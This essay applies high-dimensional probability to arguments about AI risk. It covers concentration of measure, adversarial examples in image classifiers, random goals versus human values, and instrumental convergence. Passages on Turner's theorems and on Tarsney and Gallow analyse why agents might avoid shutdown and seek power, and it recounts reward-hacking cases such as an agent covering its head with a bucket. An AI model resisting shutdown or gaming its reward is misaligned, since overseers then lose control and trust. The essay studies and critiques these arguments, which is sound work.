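A space of a million dimensions has room for at most a million mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If we draw a billion directions at random, they form about 5 × 10^17 pairs. The probability that the angle between a given pair has a cosine outside ±0.01 is at most 2 × 10^−22, so the probability that any pair does is less than one in 10,000. In *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) derive the distribution of the largest and smallest angles in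 such collections, making precise what they call folklore about high-dimensional vectors.

A random unit vector in d dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any fixed subspace whose dimension k is much smaller than d. Its projection onto that subspace has a root-mean-square length of √(k/d), which is 0.01 for a 100-dimensional subspace of a million-dimensional space.

How far a draw moves along a direction depends on its length as well as its cosine with that direction. A standard Gaussian draw in a million dimensions has a length of about 1,000 and a typical cosine of 0.001 with any fixed direction, so it moves about 1 unit along that direction despite the small cosine.

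Near-orthogonality also depends on the distribution. *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant* simulated 1,000 pairs of Gaussian vectors in 100 dimensions and found an average cosine of 0.00043. When every coordinate was replaced by its absolute value, the average rose to 0.639, an angle of about 50°. As the number of dimensions grows, the cosines of these positive vectors still concentrate, but around 2/π (about 0.637) instead of 0.

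### From a concentrated score to "almost all"

"Dangerous" is a yes-or-no property that switches at some boundary, so it isn't Lipschitz and the bounds above do not apply to it directly. If "dangerous" means that an underlying score, such as the amount of harm a system would do, is above a threshold c, the bounds can apply to that score. If the score concentrates around m with a width w that is small compared with the gap between m and c, nearly all draws fall on the same side of the threshold as m. Vershynin compares this to the zero-one laws of probability theory, under which events that depend on many random variables tend to have probability zero or one.

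For example, suppose a system's score is the average of d independent traits, each a Gaussian number with standard deviation 1, and the system counts as dangerous if its score is above 0. The score has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The table compares two distributions, one in which every trait has a mean of 0.05 and one in which every trait has a mean of −0.05.

| Traits | Dangerous if the mean is 0.05 | Dangerous if the mean is −0.05 |
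|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 100 | 69% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000,000 | all but 1 in 10^545 | 1 in 10^545 |

The means of the two distributions differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation per trait, which would be hard to notice in any one trait. The distributions give almost the same answer when there is one trait, but with 10,000 traits, almost every system is dangerous under one distribution and safe under the other.

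In high dimensions, an "almost all" verdict therefore requires only a score determined by many small contributions and a threshold that is not too close to the median. The high percentage is not evidence that the calculation used the right distribution. The direction of the verdict depends only on whether m is above or below c, and high-dimensional geometry has no bearing on that. Anyone who argues that almost all systems are dangerous, or that almost all are safe, has to defend the sign of the 0.05.

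Some properties vary between draws however many dimensions there are. For example, the first coordinate of a standard Gaussian is positive in half of all draws. The concentration bound applies to this coordinate because its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the threshold of 0 is at its median. Raising the threshold to 0.5 only lowers the probability to 31%, because the coordinate's standard deviation is 1. The average of 10,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 is fifty standard deviations above its mean, and almost no draw exceeds it.

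### Two Gaussians that hardly overlap

A small change in the distribution can reverse a conclusion about typical draws, even when the mean stays the same. For example, two Gaussians in 10,000 dimensions can both be centred on zero but have coordinate standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. By the shell calculation, draws from the first have a length of about √10,000 = 100, with a spread of 0.71. Draws from the second have a length of about 110, with a spread of 0.78.

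A sphere of radius 105 lies between the two shells. The Chernoff bound from the shell calculation gives a probability of at most about 2 × 10^−11 that a draw from the first Gaussian lands outside this sphere, and less than 8 × 10^−10 that a draw from the second lands inside it. The probability that a draw from the first reaches radius 110, where a typical draw from the second lies, is less than 10^−42. So whether almost all vectors are shorter than 105 depends on which distribution they are drawn from.

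In any single coordinate, the two distributions look almost the same. Even the best strategy for guessing which Gaussian a coordinate came from is right only 52% of the time. But someone who sees all 10,000 coordinates can check whether the vector's length is above 105 and be wrong less than once in a billion times.

Statisticians often measure such differences by the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. No general formula is known, but *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor. In this example the distance is about 0.05 for one coordinate and within a billionth of 1 for all 10,000 together.

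With more dimensions, even smaller differences in standard deviation separate the shells. If the standard deviations differ by a fraction δ, the radii differ by δ√d, while each shell stays less than 1 unit thick. A difference of 1% separates the shells in a million dimensions, where the radii are 1,000 and 1,010. In a billion dimensions, a difference of 0.1% puts the shells about 32 units apart. With infinitely many dimensions, any difference is enough for some event to have probability 1 under one Gaussian and probability 0 under the other.

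In finitely many dimensions, a result that holds with probability exactly 1 under one such Gaussian, like the theorem of Yoshida and colleagues, still holds with probability 1 under the other. A result that allows one exception in a billion draws may not carry over, because the exceptions under one distribution can be the typical draws under the other.

### Rare sets can lie close to almost every point

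Even if only one draw in a million from a Gaussian has some property, a typical draw is close to a point that has it.

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* compares a set with a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Take any set A with probability p, and consider all the points within a distance t of it. Among all sets with probability p, half-spaces have the least probable neighbourhoods of this kind. Since we can calculate the neighbourhood of a half-space exactly, we get a bound for every other set:

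P(X is within t of A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula again does not depend on the number of dimensions.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the result as a distance. If a draw lands in the set with probability p, and p is below one half, then at least half of all draws lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of the set, where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate. For p equal to one in a million and σ = 1, this distance is 4.75, and at least 99% of draws lie within about 7.1, which is 2.33 farther. These distances are the same in any number of dimensions, while the typical distance between two random draws grows from about 141 in 10,000 dimensions to about 1,414 in a million.

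The set is close, but a random step is unlikely to reach it. If the set is a half-space, the shortest path to it runs straight towards its boundary. A random step of length 7 in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to that path and usually moves the point only about 0.07 units along it. A search method that can find the right direction can reach the set with a short step.

Ford and colleagues give a practical example from image classifiers in their work on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. They consider images with 3,072 numbers each and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, which moves an image by about 5.54. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image, more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy image.

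Neural networks are not linear, but the image classifiers that the researchers tested came close to this prediction. When random noise moved a photograph of a panda a distance of about 31.4, one network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions as miniature poodles. The half-space model predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. The researchers also estimated the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error for five networks, and found distances close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows at those error rates. Developers would therefore have to reduce such a network's error rate on noisy images to make it much more robust to small changes.

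*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) makes a similar argument for data on a sphere. Almost all points on a high-dimensional sphere are close to any set that is not too small, whatever the shape of the set's boundary. The argument also requires that the data are not packed too densely into a small part of the sphere.

Isoperimetry also explains why Lipschitz functions concentrate. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 1 and median m, so the set where f ≤ m has probability at least one half. A half-space with probability one half has its boundary through the centre, so the points more than t away from it have probability 1 − Φ(t). By the isoperimetric inequality, the points more than t away from the set where f ≤ m have at most this probability. Every point within t of that set has f ≤ m + t, because f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. So f exceeds m + t with probability at most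 1 − Φ(t), which is at most ½ exp(−t²/2). Applying the same argument to −f gives the bound below the median.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses this idea to define concentration. Its *concentration function* α(ε) is the largest probability that can lie outside the ε-neighbourhood of a set with probability at least 1/2. A space is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows. For the standard Gaussian, α(ε) is 1 − Φ(ε).

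The inequality does not show that a random network is close to a trained one. For the trained Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose calculated a probability p of one in 10^360,000,000, so −Φ⁻¹(p) is approximately √(2 ln(1/p)), or about 40,700, measured in standard deviations of the initial weights. The inequality therefore guarantees only that half of all random networks are within 40,700 of the trained region. With 31 million weights, two random draws are only about 7,900 apart, and the shell has a radius of about 5,600, so the guaranteed distance is more than three times the shell's diameter.

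The bound becomes useless long before probabilities get that small. At a probability of about one in 10^13,000,000, the guaranteed distance already equals the usual distance between two random networks. Isoperimetry can therefore show that a moderately rare set lies near most points, but it gives no reason to think that a trained network is near a random one. The two might still be close, but showing that would require a different argument.

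### When draws do not share the same properties

A mixture of distributions can produce groups of draws with different properties. In Klartag's example, a fair coin decides whether a point is drawn from a sphere of radius √(d/2) or one of radius √(3d/2). Every coordinate has variance 1, but in 10,000 dimensions half the draws have length 70.7 and the other half 122.5. Length is therefore a Lipschitz function with constant 1 that does not concentrate around a single value. Other Lipschitz functions still concentrate within each sphere, but the value may differ between the two. If the two values lie on opposite sides of a threshold for being "dangerous", half the draws are dangerous in any number of dimensions, and a biased coin would change that share.

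Heavy tails can have a similar effect. Klartag shows that if the coordinates are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and an average fourth power of at most 100, the length is usually within about 10 of √d. If the average fourth power is larger, a few extreme coordinates may determine the length. Suppose each of 10,000 coordinates is 0 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise is either 100 or −100. The variance is 1, but the average fourth power is 10,000. About 37% of draws are all zeros and have length 0. Another 37% have one non-zero coordinate and length 100, and 18% have two non-zero coordinates and length 141.

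Adding enough dimensions would solve this problem. With 100 million such coordinates, about 10,000 are non-zero in each draw, give or take 100, and the length is within about 0.5% of 10,000. But if the coordinates have infinite variance, as they do under a Cauchy distribution, the largest few dominate the length no matter how many dimensions there are.

The number of coordinates can also be misleading if most of the variation occurs in a few directions. Vershynin notes that this is common in real data, which often cluster around a low-dimensional subspace. His covariance formulas suggest a way to measure the effect on angles. If λᵢ are the variances along the main perpendicular directions, the average squared length of a draw is Σλᵢ, and the average squared dot product of two independent draws is Σλᵢ². The squared cosine is therefore roughly Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)². For equal variances this is 1/d,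 as before, so its inverse, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², serves as an *effective number of dimensions*.

Suppose a distribution has a million dimensions, with a variance of a million in ten of them and 1 in the rest. The effective number of dimensions is about 12, so the cosine between two random draws has a spread of about 0.3, compared with 0.001 if all the variances were equal. Two random draws are therefore often far from perpendicular.

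Even if the distribution is concentrated, the score may jump. Zhao, in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, gives a bound that makes the condition explicit for independent coordinates. If changing the i-th coordinate alone never changes the score by more than cᵢ, the probability that the score exceeds its mean by λ or more is at most

exp(−2λ² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_d²)).

For the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, each toss changes the result by at most 1/10,000, so the sum of squared effects in the bound's denominator is also 1/10,000. The probability that the share exceeds its mean by 0.05 or more is then at most 2 × 10^−22. If the score also gains 1 whenever the first toss is heads, the scores form two narrow groups about 1 apart. The denominator is then slightly above 1, and the bound no longer rules out large deviations. Concentration also fails for whether the total number of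 heads is odd or even. Any single toss can change the answer, and the probability of an odd number is 50% for any number of fair tosses.

Klartag points out that a function usually only needs to be Lipschitz on average to concentrate. On a sphere of radius 1, the variance of a smooth function is at most its average squared slope divided by d − 1. A score can therefore have a few very steep places and still concentrate, provided that random draws seldom land there. The danger posed by an AI system could behave like the share of heads if it builds up from many small features, but if it depends on one feature that works like a switch, the number of other features does not matter.

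It may be unclear whether real data meet these conditions. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) raise this problem for the theorems about adversarial examples, which assume that inputs come from a concentrated distribution. They developed a method that estimates concentration from a sample and proved that its estimates converge to the true value. They then applied it to several image datasets, instead of assuming that images are concentrated because they have many pixels.

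## Goals drawn at random are almost all unrelated to human values

Two different lists of values can describe the same goal. For example, one goal gives the garden a value of 0.2, the car park 0.9 and the pond 0.5. If we add 10 to every value, or double every value, the machine still makes the same choices. This holds even for choices between gambles, if the machine maximises *expected utility*, the average of the values weighted by their probabilities.

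### Goals as points on a sphere

We can remove this redundancy by subtracting the average from every value and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. The machine's goal becomes about (−0.67, 0.74, −0.07). Apart from complete indifference, every goal over three outcomes then corresponds to one point on a circle. Goals over n outcomes form the surface of a sphere in n − 1 dimensions, because subtracting the average removes one dimension.

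Gaussian value lists have nearly equal lengths, but this thin shell is irrelevant to goals because a list's length has no effect on what an agent chooses. Only the angle between goals matters, and in this form its cosine equals the correlation between the two goals' values across all outcomes.

Let a fixed vector h stand for human values. People disagree, so h would have to be some compromise between them, but the argument works for any fixed vector. If we draw a goal uniformly at random from the sphere, its cosine with h has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 1), by the formula for random directions. The standard deviation is about 0.001 for a million outcomes and about 7 × 10^−46 for 2^300 outcomes.

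Nearly every random goal is therefore almost perpendicular to human values, neither aligned with them nor opposed to them. Goals close to the opposite of h are just as rare as goals close to h. With Gaussian values, an agent whose goal has a cosine of 0.001 with h would agree with humanity 50.03% of the time about which of two randomly chosen outcomes is better.

### The best outcome for a random goal

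A capable agent brings about the outcome it values most among those it can reach, and it values that outcome far more than a typical one. If the values of a million outcomes are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the highest is about 4.9 on average, while a typical one is between −1 and 1. We can therefore learn little about the outcome the agent will choose from how much it values typical ones.

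However, the agent's values are independent of human values, so the outcome it chooses is as likely to be good or bad for people as one picked at random. The outcome's human value has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it has a 1% chance of being in the best 1% for humans and the same chance of being in the worst 1%.

This holds even if human values are not Gaussian. A uniform draw from the sphere treats all outcomes alike, so each of the n outcomes is equally likely to be the random goal's favourite. The expected value to people of perfectly pursuing a random goal is therefore the mean of h over all outcomes.

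An argument that random goals are dangerous needs a further premise. That premise could be that average outcomes are fatal, or that most goals, whatever they are about, reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

### The premise that average outcomes are fatal

Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, and people survive only if 20 particular facts hold, such as breathable air and a tolerable temperature. Survivable outcomes then make up 2^−20 of the total, about one in a million, and the outcome that ranks highest under a random goal has the same chance of being survivable. Some proponents compare this to thermodynamics. In their view, a powerful system without human values steers the world into an arbitrary state, and almost all such states are deadly.

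But the one-in-a-million figure depends on how we list the outcomes. Inhabited worlds differ in ways that empty worlds cannot, such as which languages people speak. If we add 20 yes-or-no facts that apply only to inhabited worlds, each inhabited outcome splits into 2^20 outcomes. About half of the enlarged list is then survivable, even though the physical conditions for life haven't changed.

The premise also relies on agents that care about everything. If all 2^300 values are independent, every fact almost surely makes some difference to the agent, so it has a reason to rearrange even the air. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Repurposing people's atoms would only delay the delivery. Such an agent has no preference about most facts and can leave them as they are, which includes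 leaving people alive.

MIRI argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and control. This argument relies on the second premise and doesn't require the AI's favourite outcome to be random.

### The premise that most goals favour staying switched on

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, including survival and resources. He called this *instrumental convergence*. A simple calculation shows why survival might be one of these goals.

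Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state or reach any one of N other final states, and the rewards for all N + 1 states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The probability that shutdown is best is therefore

1/(N + 1).

The chance that shutdown has the highest reward is 50% with one alternative, 10% with nine and 0.1% with 999. The shape of the reward distribution does not matter. We can get the same result without a distribution by assigning any N + 1 different rewards to shutdown and its N alternatives in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in exactly 1/(N + 1) of these orders.

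Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves between finitely many states and collects a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. To define "most", they take any reward function, reassign its rewards to the states in all possible ways, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

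The proof mainly relies on swapping rewards between matching states. Suppose a right-hand room offers the same options as a left-hand room, under different labels, plus some extra ones. For any reward function that makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favors left therefore has its own counterpart that favors right, so those that favor left can never be a majority.

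A state's *power* is the best future reward an agent can obtain from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and rescaled. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions for agents that maximise long-run average reward, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

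Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown implies only that such agents tend not to remain forever in any one given state, whether that state is shutdown or standing on a particular spot on the floor. Because an agent cannot leave shutdown, it must avoid entering it at all. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The researchers conjectured that such policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the speculation to nearly all available resources. But the researchers wrote in the paper that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

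### Objections to counting reward functions

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. With one shutdown state and 1,000 alternatives, independent rewards favour shutdown about 0.1% of the time. If 9,000 dream states replace the shutdown state, they favour Dreamland 90% of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland.

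A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up counting each state separately, since the 1,000 alternatives to shutdown might also be much the same to the agent. If they fall into four groups with equal rewards within each group, shutdown is best 20% of the time, not 0.1%.

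Thorstad also doubts that shuffled goals tell us anything about an actual agent. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. In three quarters of the possible shuffles of these values, his favourite option is a crime. Listing more crimes increases that share, but it does not make him more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing and moral learning did not shuffle his values at random. Turner and colleagues had already noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffled versions are more likely than others.

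Turner later rejected the theorems as a basis for forecasts. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them. The second extended the results to agents that are not optimal, provided that changing something like the reward function can redirect their choices. He now thinks he misdirected thousands of hours because he believed that *reinforcement learning*, which trains systems with rewards, produces systems that try to maximise reward. He argues that in modern methods reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the policy that would maximise a reward function is a poor guide to the policy that training produces. His proofs are still valid, and he grants in a comment that long training on outcomes in rich environments could be "a very bad idea" and could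 well produce agents with broad ambitions.

### Other models of random goals

Turner's agents receive rewards from states, while an agent in Gallow's model can value whole worlds, including the choices it makes in them. Gallow draws the value of each world independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between two acts, such as accepting or resisting shutdown, a random goal is then equally likely to favour either. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the best.

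Gallow does find some weaker tendencies. Suppose the values of worlds are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and an act leads to world W with probability P(W). Over random goals, the act's expected utility has standard deviation

σ × √(sum of P(W)² over all worlds).

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility across random goals is σ if the act has a certain result and 0.1σ if it spreads its probability evenly over 100 worlds. The more an act's expected utility varies between goals, the more often it is the highest of the available acts, and also the lowest. In a choice between one certain act and nine acts that each spread over 100 different worlds, the certain act has the highest expected utility for about 44% of random goals. Gallow points out that this need not favour survival, because keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may have a less certain result than ending its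 life.

Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's current desires and a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards later choices is closest to Turner's result, since if an early act keeps 1,000 plans available, any of them could be the best plan. But those plans may be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow wrote, in reply to critics of his paper's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

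*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues for the value of survival to an agent without counting states. If a surviving agent can always do nothing, with the same result as being dead, then surviving gives it every option that death does and usually more, so no goal would make survival worse than death. This is a stronger result than showing that most goals favor survival, but it requires that the agent gives up nothing to survive, and real choices usually involve trade-offs.

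When abilities involve trade-offs, it is not always well defined which one gives an agent more power. Tarsney compares two abilities in a lottery over n outcomes. One lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose n = 10 and an agent values each outcome it likes at 1 and any other at 0. An agent that likes all but one outcome has an expected value of 1 with the first ability and 0.92 with the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has an expected value of 0.11 with the first and 0.25 with the second. So no general ranking of power can predict which ability a random agent will choose.

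Tarsney makes a much firmer prediction about agents that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want it unless they already expected a very good result or had to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Humans would not necessarily lose power as a result. For example, when several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other, as one would expect of an agent with a random goal.

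Whether an agent is dangerous also depends on how strongly it wants power. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of foreigners. The danger premise therefore has to be that most goals favour taking power from people even if that means sacrificing everything else the agent values, and none of the theorems establishes this.

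### Goals that partly agree with human values

Developers do not try to build systems with random goals. Suppose that training produces a goal u with some correlation ρ to human values:

u = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) z.

Here h and z are independent lists of standard Gaussian numbers, one per outcome, and z is the part of the goal unrelated to human values. Nearly every draw of z gives a goal whose cosine with h is close to ρ. For ρ = 0.5 and a million outcomes, the cosine typically differs from 0.5 by less than 0.001. These goals point in a huge number of directions, but they all agree with human values to nearly the same degree.

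If an outcome has value x to the agent, its expected value to humans is ρx. The agent's best outcome is worth about 4.86 to it, so the expected value of that outcome to humans is about 4.86ρ. The best outcome for humans is also worth about 4.86 to them, so an optimiser with correlation ρ is expected to achieve a fraction ρ of the attainable human value, measured from the average outcome.

| Correlation ρ | Human value of the agent's best outcome | Spread | Outcomes, out of a million, that would be better for humans |
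|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 313,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 0.9 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 4.38 | 0.5 | 6 |

Here optimisation helps people. A correlation of 0.5 may sound poor, but it gets an outcome in the top 1% for humans.

If average outcomes are fatal, half of the attainable value may still not be enough. Suppose that people survive only in the best fraction s of the n outcomes. In the Gaussian model, this fraction begins at a human value of about √(2 ln(1/s)), and the best outcome has a value of about √(2 ln n). The agent's choice is therefore likely to be survivable once

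ρ² > ln(1/s) / ln n, approximately.

With 2^300 outcomes, of which the best fraction 2^−20 are survivable, the threshold correlation is ρ ≈ 0.26. A goal with a correlation of 0.3 leads to a survivable outcome about 91% of the time, while an unrelated goal does so about once in a million. Survivable outcomes are equally rare in both cases, but in this model an optimiser whose goal is even modestly correlated with human values searches so many outcomes that it usually finds a survivable one.

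### When the errors have heavy tails

Those figures depend on Gaussian errors, which are rarely extreme. Suppose instead that the agent's goal is human values plus an error, u = h + e, where h is still Gaussian but e follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same variance as h. This distribution is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The correlation between u and h is 0.71, the same as with Gaussian errors of equal variance.

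Among a million outcomes, the highest human value is about 4.9, but the largest error is typically about 67. The agent's favourite outcome almost always has a very large error, and its expected value to humans is only 0.06, compared with 3.4 if the errors were Gaussian. Agents with these two kinds of error have the same angle to human values and rank most pairs of outcomes in broadly similar ways, but the agent with Gaussian errors delivers 71% of the attainable value and the other delivers about 1%.

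With Gaussian errors, an outcome that scores very high is usually both good for people and somewhat overrated, while with heavy-tailed errors it is usually enormously overrated. If human values have the heavy tails and the errors do not, the agent's favourite is usually one of the few outcomes that are extraordinarily good for people, and humans get nearly all of the attainable value.

Known failures of reward design resemble the bad case, because the agents found outcomes that scored far above their worth. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was rewarded for the height of a red brick's top surface when it let go, and it stood the brick on end instead of stacking it. He argues that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand morality well enough to avoid such errors. He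 told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused. This is encouraging about ordinary requests, but the question tests only one outcome, and heavy tails concern the worst errors among all the outcomes a powerful optimiser could find.

### Do AI systems end up with random goals?

The word "orthogonal" has two meanings here. Two goals are geometrically orthogonal if their values are uncorrelated. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it could be true even if the goals of every AI system ever built had a cosine of 0.99 with human values. And if the thesis were false and high intelligence ruled out, say, half of the sphere of possible goals, nearly all random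 goals would still be close to perpendicular to human values.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people start by claiming that intelligent systems could have strange goals, then wrongly treat this as showing that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. They then add that human-compatible goals are a tiny fraction of possible goals and conclude that misalignment is almost certain. In the author's small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one, although some may have been thinking of logical rather than statistical relationships. The essay lists reasons to expect a connection in practice. The most important may be that nearly all developers want human-compatible systems, and such systems might not be much harder to build than others.

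*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* gives a reason to expect independence anyway. If a system behaves well in training whatever its goal, and training therefore cannot select among goals, developers have no control over which goal it ends up with. According to the essay, good early behaviour would not help much, because further training may replace the system's machinery with a more capable version whose goals are located elsewhere in the network. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, might produce a different goal.

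Even if all this is right, it shows that the goal is hard to predict or control, not that it is drawn uniformly from the sphere. Nobody can predict the exact temperature in London on a given day next year, but it will not be 70°C. Similarly, goals learned from human text and human-designed tasks could be unpredictable in detail and still have a correlation well above zero with human values.

A more careful version of the pessimistic argument starts with a system that has a useful goal, rather than a goal drawn uniformly at random, and supposes that growing intelligence changes that goal slightly. If survivable goals form a thin thread through an enormous space, almost any change moves the goal off the thread, because nearly all directions lead away from it. The opposing view is that human values are broad, so survivable goals fill a region with some thickness in every direction, and small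 changes stay inside it.

Counting directions can't settle which of these views is right. Adding a random disturbance of length 0.1 to a goal of length 1 leaves a cosine of about 0.995 with the original, and a disturbance of length 0.5 leaves about 0.89. If the errors are light-tailed, optimizing the disturbed goal still achieves 99.5% or 89% of the attainable value, even though that goal no longer matches the original exactly. If the errors are heavy-tailed, even the smaller disturbance could be disastrous.

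The dispute is about how the best outcome changes when the goal changes a little. Suppose people need a billionth of the resources an AI could use, and the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. The AI would then spare people if it valued their survival at more than a billionth of everything else, which makes the range of goals that people would survive look broad. An objection on the companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that the AI might still prefer some other use of those resources.

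## How the choice of distribution over goals changes the answer

Most of the calculations about random goals assumed that every direction in goal space is equally likely. But "a random goal" could just as well mean one drawn from a different distribution. An old puzzle about circles shows how much the answer can depend on this choice.

### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. He asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle, and he found three answers.

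One way to draw a random chord of a circle is to pick two random points on the circumference and join them. If the inscribed equilateral triangle is turned so that one corner sits at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. A second way is to pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A side of the triangle at right angles to the radius crosses it halfway along, and chords nearer the centre are longer, so the probability is 1/2. A third way is to pick a random point anywhere in the disc and draw the chord whose midpoint is there. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in an inner disc with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

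All three calculations are correct. The first spreads probability evenly over endpoints, the second over distances and the third over area, and "random" could mean any of these. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer should stay the same if someone moves or resizes the circle, as it would for straws thrown from far away, and that only 1/2 meets this condition. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the other answers also meet it under other procedures, such as throwing a dart to fix the midpoint. The question has a definite answer only once someone specifies the procedure.

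### From different answers to opposite ones

Bertrand's answers range only from 1/4 to 1/2, but the gap grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose we choose a point in a d-dimensional ball, either by drawing its distance from the centre uniformly or by drawing the point uniformly from the volume. The chance that it lies within half a radius of the centre is 1/2 under the first rule, for every d, and 2^−d under the second. When d = 2, these are two of Bertrand's answers, but when d = 100, the second is about 8 × 10^−31.

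A change of coordinates can turn "almost none" into "almost all". Suppose a barrel holds wine and water, with between a third as much and three times as much wine as water. If the ratio of wine to water is evenly distributed between 1/3 and 3, the probability that the barrel holds at most two parts wine to one part water is 5/8, but if the ratio of water to wine is evenly distributed over the same range, the probability is 15/16.

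The two distributions differ only modestly for one barrel. Suppose, though, that a cellar holds 10,000 independent barrels and counts as weak if more than 80% of them pass the test. Under the first distribution, 62.5% of the barrels pass, give or take 0.5 percentage points, so almost no cellar is weak. Almost every cellar is weak under the second distribution, because 93.8% of the barrels pass, give or take 0.2 points.

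Switching from a ratio r to its inverse stretches the scale unevenly. An even stretch would change nothing, because every region would grow in proportion. Here, a short interval near r changes length by a factor of 1/r², which ranges from 9 at r = 1/3 to 1/9 at r = 3. With 10,000 barrels, 10,000 of these factors multiply together. At a typical cellar drawn from the first distribution, the second distribution's density is about 10^−3200 times the first's.

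A goal can contain the same kind of ratio. The value an AI places on people relative to paperclips is the inverse of the value it places on paperclips relative to people, so a uniform distribution over one ratio is not uniform over the other. A choice of distribution that hardly matters for one quantity can determine the conclusion when there are thousands, as with the two Gaussians that differ only slightly in spread.

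### Four ways to draw a goal

The table compares four distributions that someone might have in mind when talking about random goals.

| What is random | Typical draw | Effective number of dimensions | Near-certain verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each of 2^300 detailed outcomes | A list without any pattern | About 2 × 10^90 | Yes, the goal is unrelated to human values |
| The weights on ten human-readable features | An understandable mixture of likes and dislikes | 10 | No |
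| A program, weighted by its length | Something with a short description in the chosen language | No fixed number | Only if human-compatible goals need longer descriptions |
| The weights on concepts learned from human text | A motive that a character in a book might have | Unknown, possibly few | Depends on what the concepts have in common |

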